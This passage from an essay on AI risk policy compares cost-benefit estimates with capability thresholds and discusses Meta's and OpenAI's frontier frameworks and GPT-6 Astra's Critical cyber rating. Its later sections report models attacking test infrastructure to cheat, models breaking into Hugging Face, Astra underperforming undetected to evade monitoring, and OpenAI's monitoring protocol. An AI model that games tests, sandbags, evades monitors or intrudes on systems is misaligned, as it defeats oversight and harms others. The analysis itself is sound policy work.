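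A restriction can still be worthwhile until the substitute arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, caught up with Mythos 5 after five months. If an open model caught up with the model in the example just as quickly, withdrawing the model until then would prevent about $417 million of harm and cost about $4 million in lost use. Keeping it withdrawn for the rest of the year would cost almost $6 million more without preventing any more harm.

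Even the $417 million may be too high, because some attackers might wait for the open model. The restriction would then delay their attacks, and whether it prevented any harm would depend on how well defenders had used the five months.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the value of being able to change course. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $20 million in benefits and carry a 3 percent chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $15 million, so publishing now has an expected net benefit of $5 million and passes the test.

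But suppose the developer could learn whether the harm would occur if it kept the weights private for six months, and that waiting would halve the benefits of publishing. It would then publish only if the model proved safe, which has a 97 percent chance of happening, and would gain $10 million. Waiting would have an expected benefit of $9.7 million, almost twice that of publishing now.

This reasoning applies much less to a model that the developer serves online. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers chemical, biological and cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes, because the developer can withdraw a model if people clearly misuse it, and will probably notice small misuses before large ones. That expectation is reasonable for fraud and most hacking but dangerous for pandemics, because the first successful misuse could start one.

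Rare disasters are also hard to weigh, because nobody knows how likely they are. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If withdrawing the model in the example lowered the chance of one by 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be $100 million, or ten times the cost of withdrawal. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 10 million, the benefit would be only $1 million. No test of a model can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the result depends mostly on what the person doing the calculation already believed. Rare benefits, such as a cure that nobody would have found without the model's help, are just as hard to estimate.

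A restriction also gives someone the power to decide who can use a model. An analyst could in principle count this as a cost, but there is no obvious way to value it. The cost may also look small in each decision and still become large over time. Ten restrictions could each pass a cost-benefit test and together leave a few companies and officials in control of the best models.

Anderljung and Hazell point out that some measures work best when few people know the details, as speed cameras do when drivers don't know where they are. But secrecy also makes a developer's power to block people harder to check, because outsiders need details to judge whether it is blocking the right ones.

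Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The filter in the example blocks 10,000 legitimate uses a year. If these are spread across 10,000 people, each loses $10 and may hardly notice, but if they all belong to 100 security researchers, each loses $1,000 worth of work. Anthropic's ban on code-breaking is closer to the second case.

Misuse of a model can harm people who never used it. A developer that considers only its own finances will count every lost customer but little of this harm. The law can change this by making whoever can prevent the loss bear it. Anderljung and Hazell cite the American rule that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

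### Threshold rules at Meta

Many of the costs and benefits are hard to quantify, so companies understandably prefer simpler rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI, of which nine used capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Governments have begun to ask for thresholds too. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe theirs. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

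Meta's policy changed substantially between versions. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the Critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. The successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, puts more emphasis on continuing with precautions.

| Level | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
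| High | Withhold release | Release only once precautions have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | Release with suitable precautions | Release with precautions that depend on test results and the type of release |

The new response at the Critical level sounds weaker because Meta's own executives decide what is acceptable. But Meta sets a stricter condition elsewhere in the document: it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta keeps to this, development would still stop whenever safeguards didn't reduce the risk enough.

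Meta has also widened the definition of Critical. Before, a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters Meta had identified. Now a model reaches it if continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to one. The level also covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate, if Meta cannot make the planned release safe. This is a sensible way to handle the pandemic problem, because Meta can act on its uncertainty without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

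Meta's framework covers only disasters that are immediate or cannot feasibly be repaired, and that nobody could cause in the same way without general-purpose AI. Meta deals with slower or partly repairable harms under other policies, so the framework's thresholds do not replace a comparison of costs and benefits for everyday misuse.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new danger with no ready precedent.

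| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
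| What OpenAI promises | Safeguards before release, and strong security during development | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison captures the accumulated effect of many small improvements.

Deciding whether a model has reached a level is partly a matter of judgement. A group of senior staff considers the test results and how reliable the tests are, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who can reject it. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

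### What GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating required

OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI started strengthening its safeguards without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent.

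If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. (Astra was not one of those models.) Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. One large training run stayed on hold until August 28.

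OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. To check whether Astra might attack systems on its own initiative, OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did.

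OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The public version came with stronger filters and with monitoring of Astra's own actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

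The Critical rating led to expensive precautions, but not to a complete halt. OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and did not say what those safeguards should be. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it still described the revision as future work. In effect, the company was deciding what the rule required while applying it to a model it wanted to release.

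That does not show that the safeguards were too weak. But a threshold that does not specify the response restrains a company less than it seems to, because the company must still make the hardest decision when it has the most to gain from being lenient.

### When a threshold works better than an estimate

A threshold is most useful when the person deciding has a stake in the answer. In the worked example, someone who thought each misuse cost $6 million would withdraw the model, while someone who thought it cost $4 million would keep it and add the filter. Nobody could prove either number wrong. A company that wants to release a model can easily persuade itself of the lower number, but would find it harder to explain why a model that had crossed a published threshold should be treated as if it hadn't.

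Thresholds also make sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and its probability unknown. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Outsiders can check whether a threshold has been crossed more easily than they can check a long calculation, and rivals can agree on a threshold without first agreeing on how much every use of AI is worth.

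An estimate is better when harms are frequent, measurable and fairly easy to repair. With fraud, for example, a company can adjust a filter, see what happens, and adjust it again. Estimates can also account for what other models can do. Comparing the jailbroken Fable 5 with other public models might have prevented the June order against Anthropic.

Thresholds also look more exact than they are. In one biology test, models predict which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 0.528, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. OpenAI chose that threshold with advice from experts, but a model scoring 0.59 is hardly safer than one scoring 0.61. The company stopped using another biology test, partly because some early versions of a model had found a clue to the answers in a variable's name.

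Models may also learn to perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this on its own, but a model that did would make estimates misleading and could stay below a threshold it should have crossed.

Some dangers may also fall just outside a definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's High level for cybersecurity depends on a model's ability to automate attacks, though a model might make human hackers much more dangerous before it could do that.

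Companies can also change their thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. The change may have been justified, since the old rule would have kept many useful models off the market and OpenAI may have had good reason to think safeguards could make them safe. But a company can make such a change easily, which is an argument for putting the most important thresholds into law.

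The best arrangement is probably to use a threshold to decide when a developer must act and an estimate to decide what it should do. OpenAI already does something like this by asking its internal advisers to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The developer would have to show why each run was safe enough, and could not rely only on the model scoring below a certain level.

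A threshold rule should also cover what happens when a substitute becomes available, or the precautions may continue after they have stopped preventing harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a very low minimum if the other developer has no safeguards.
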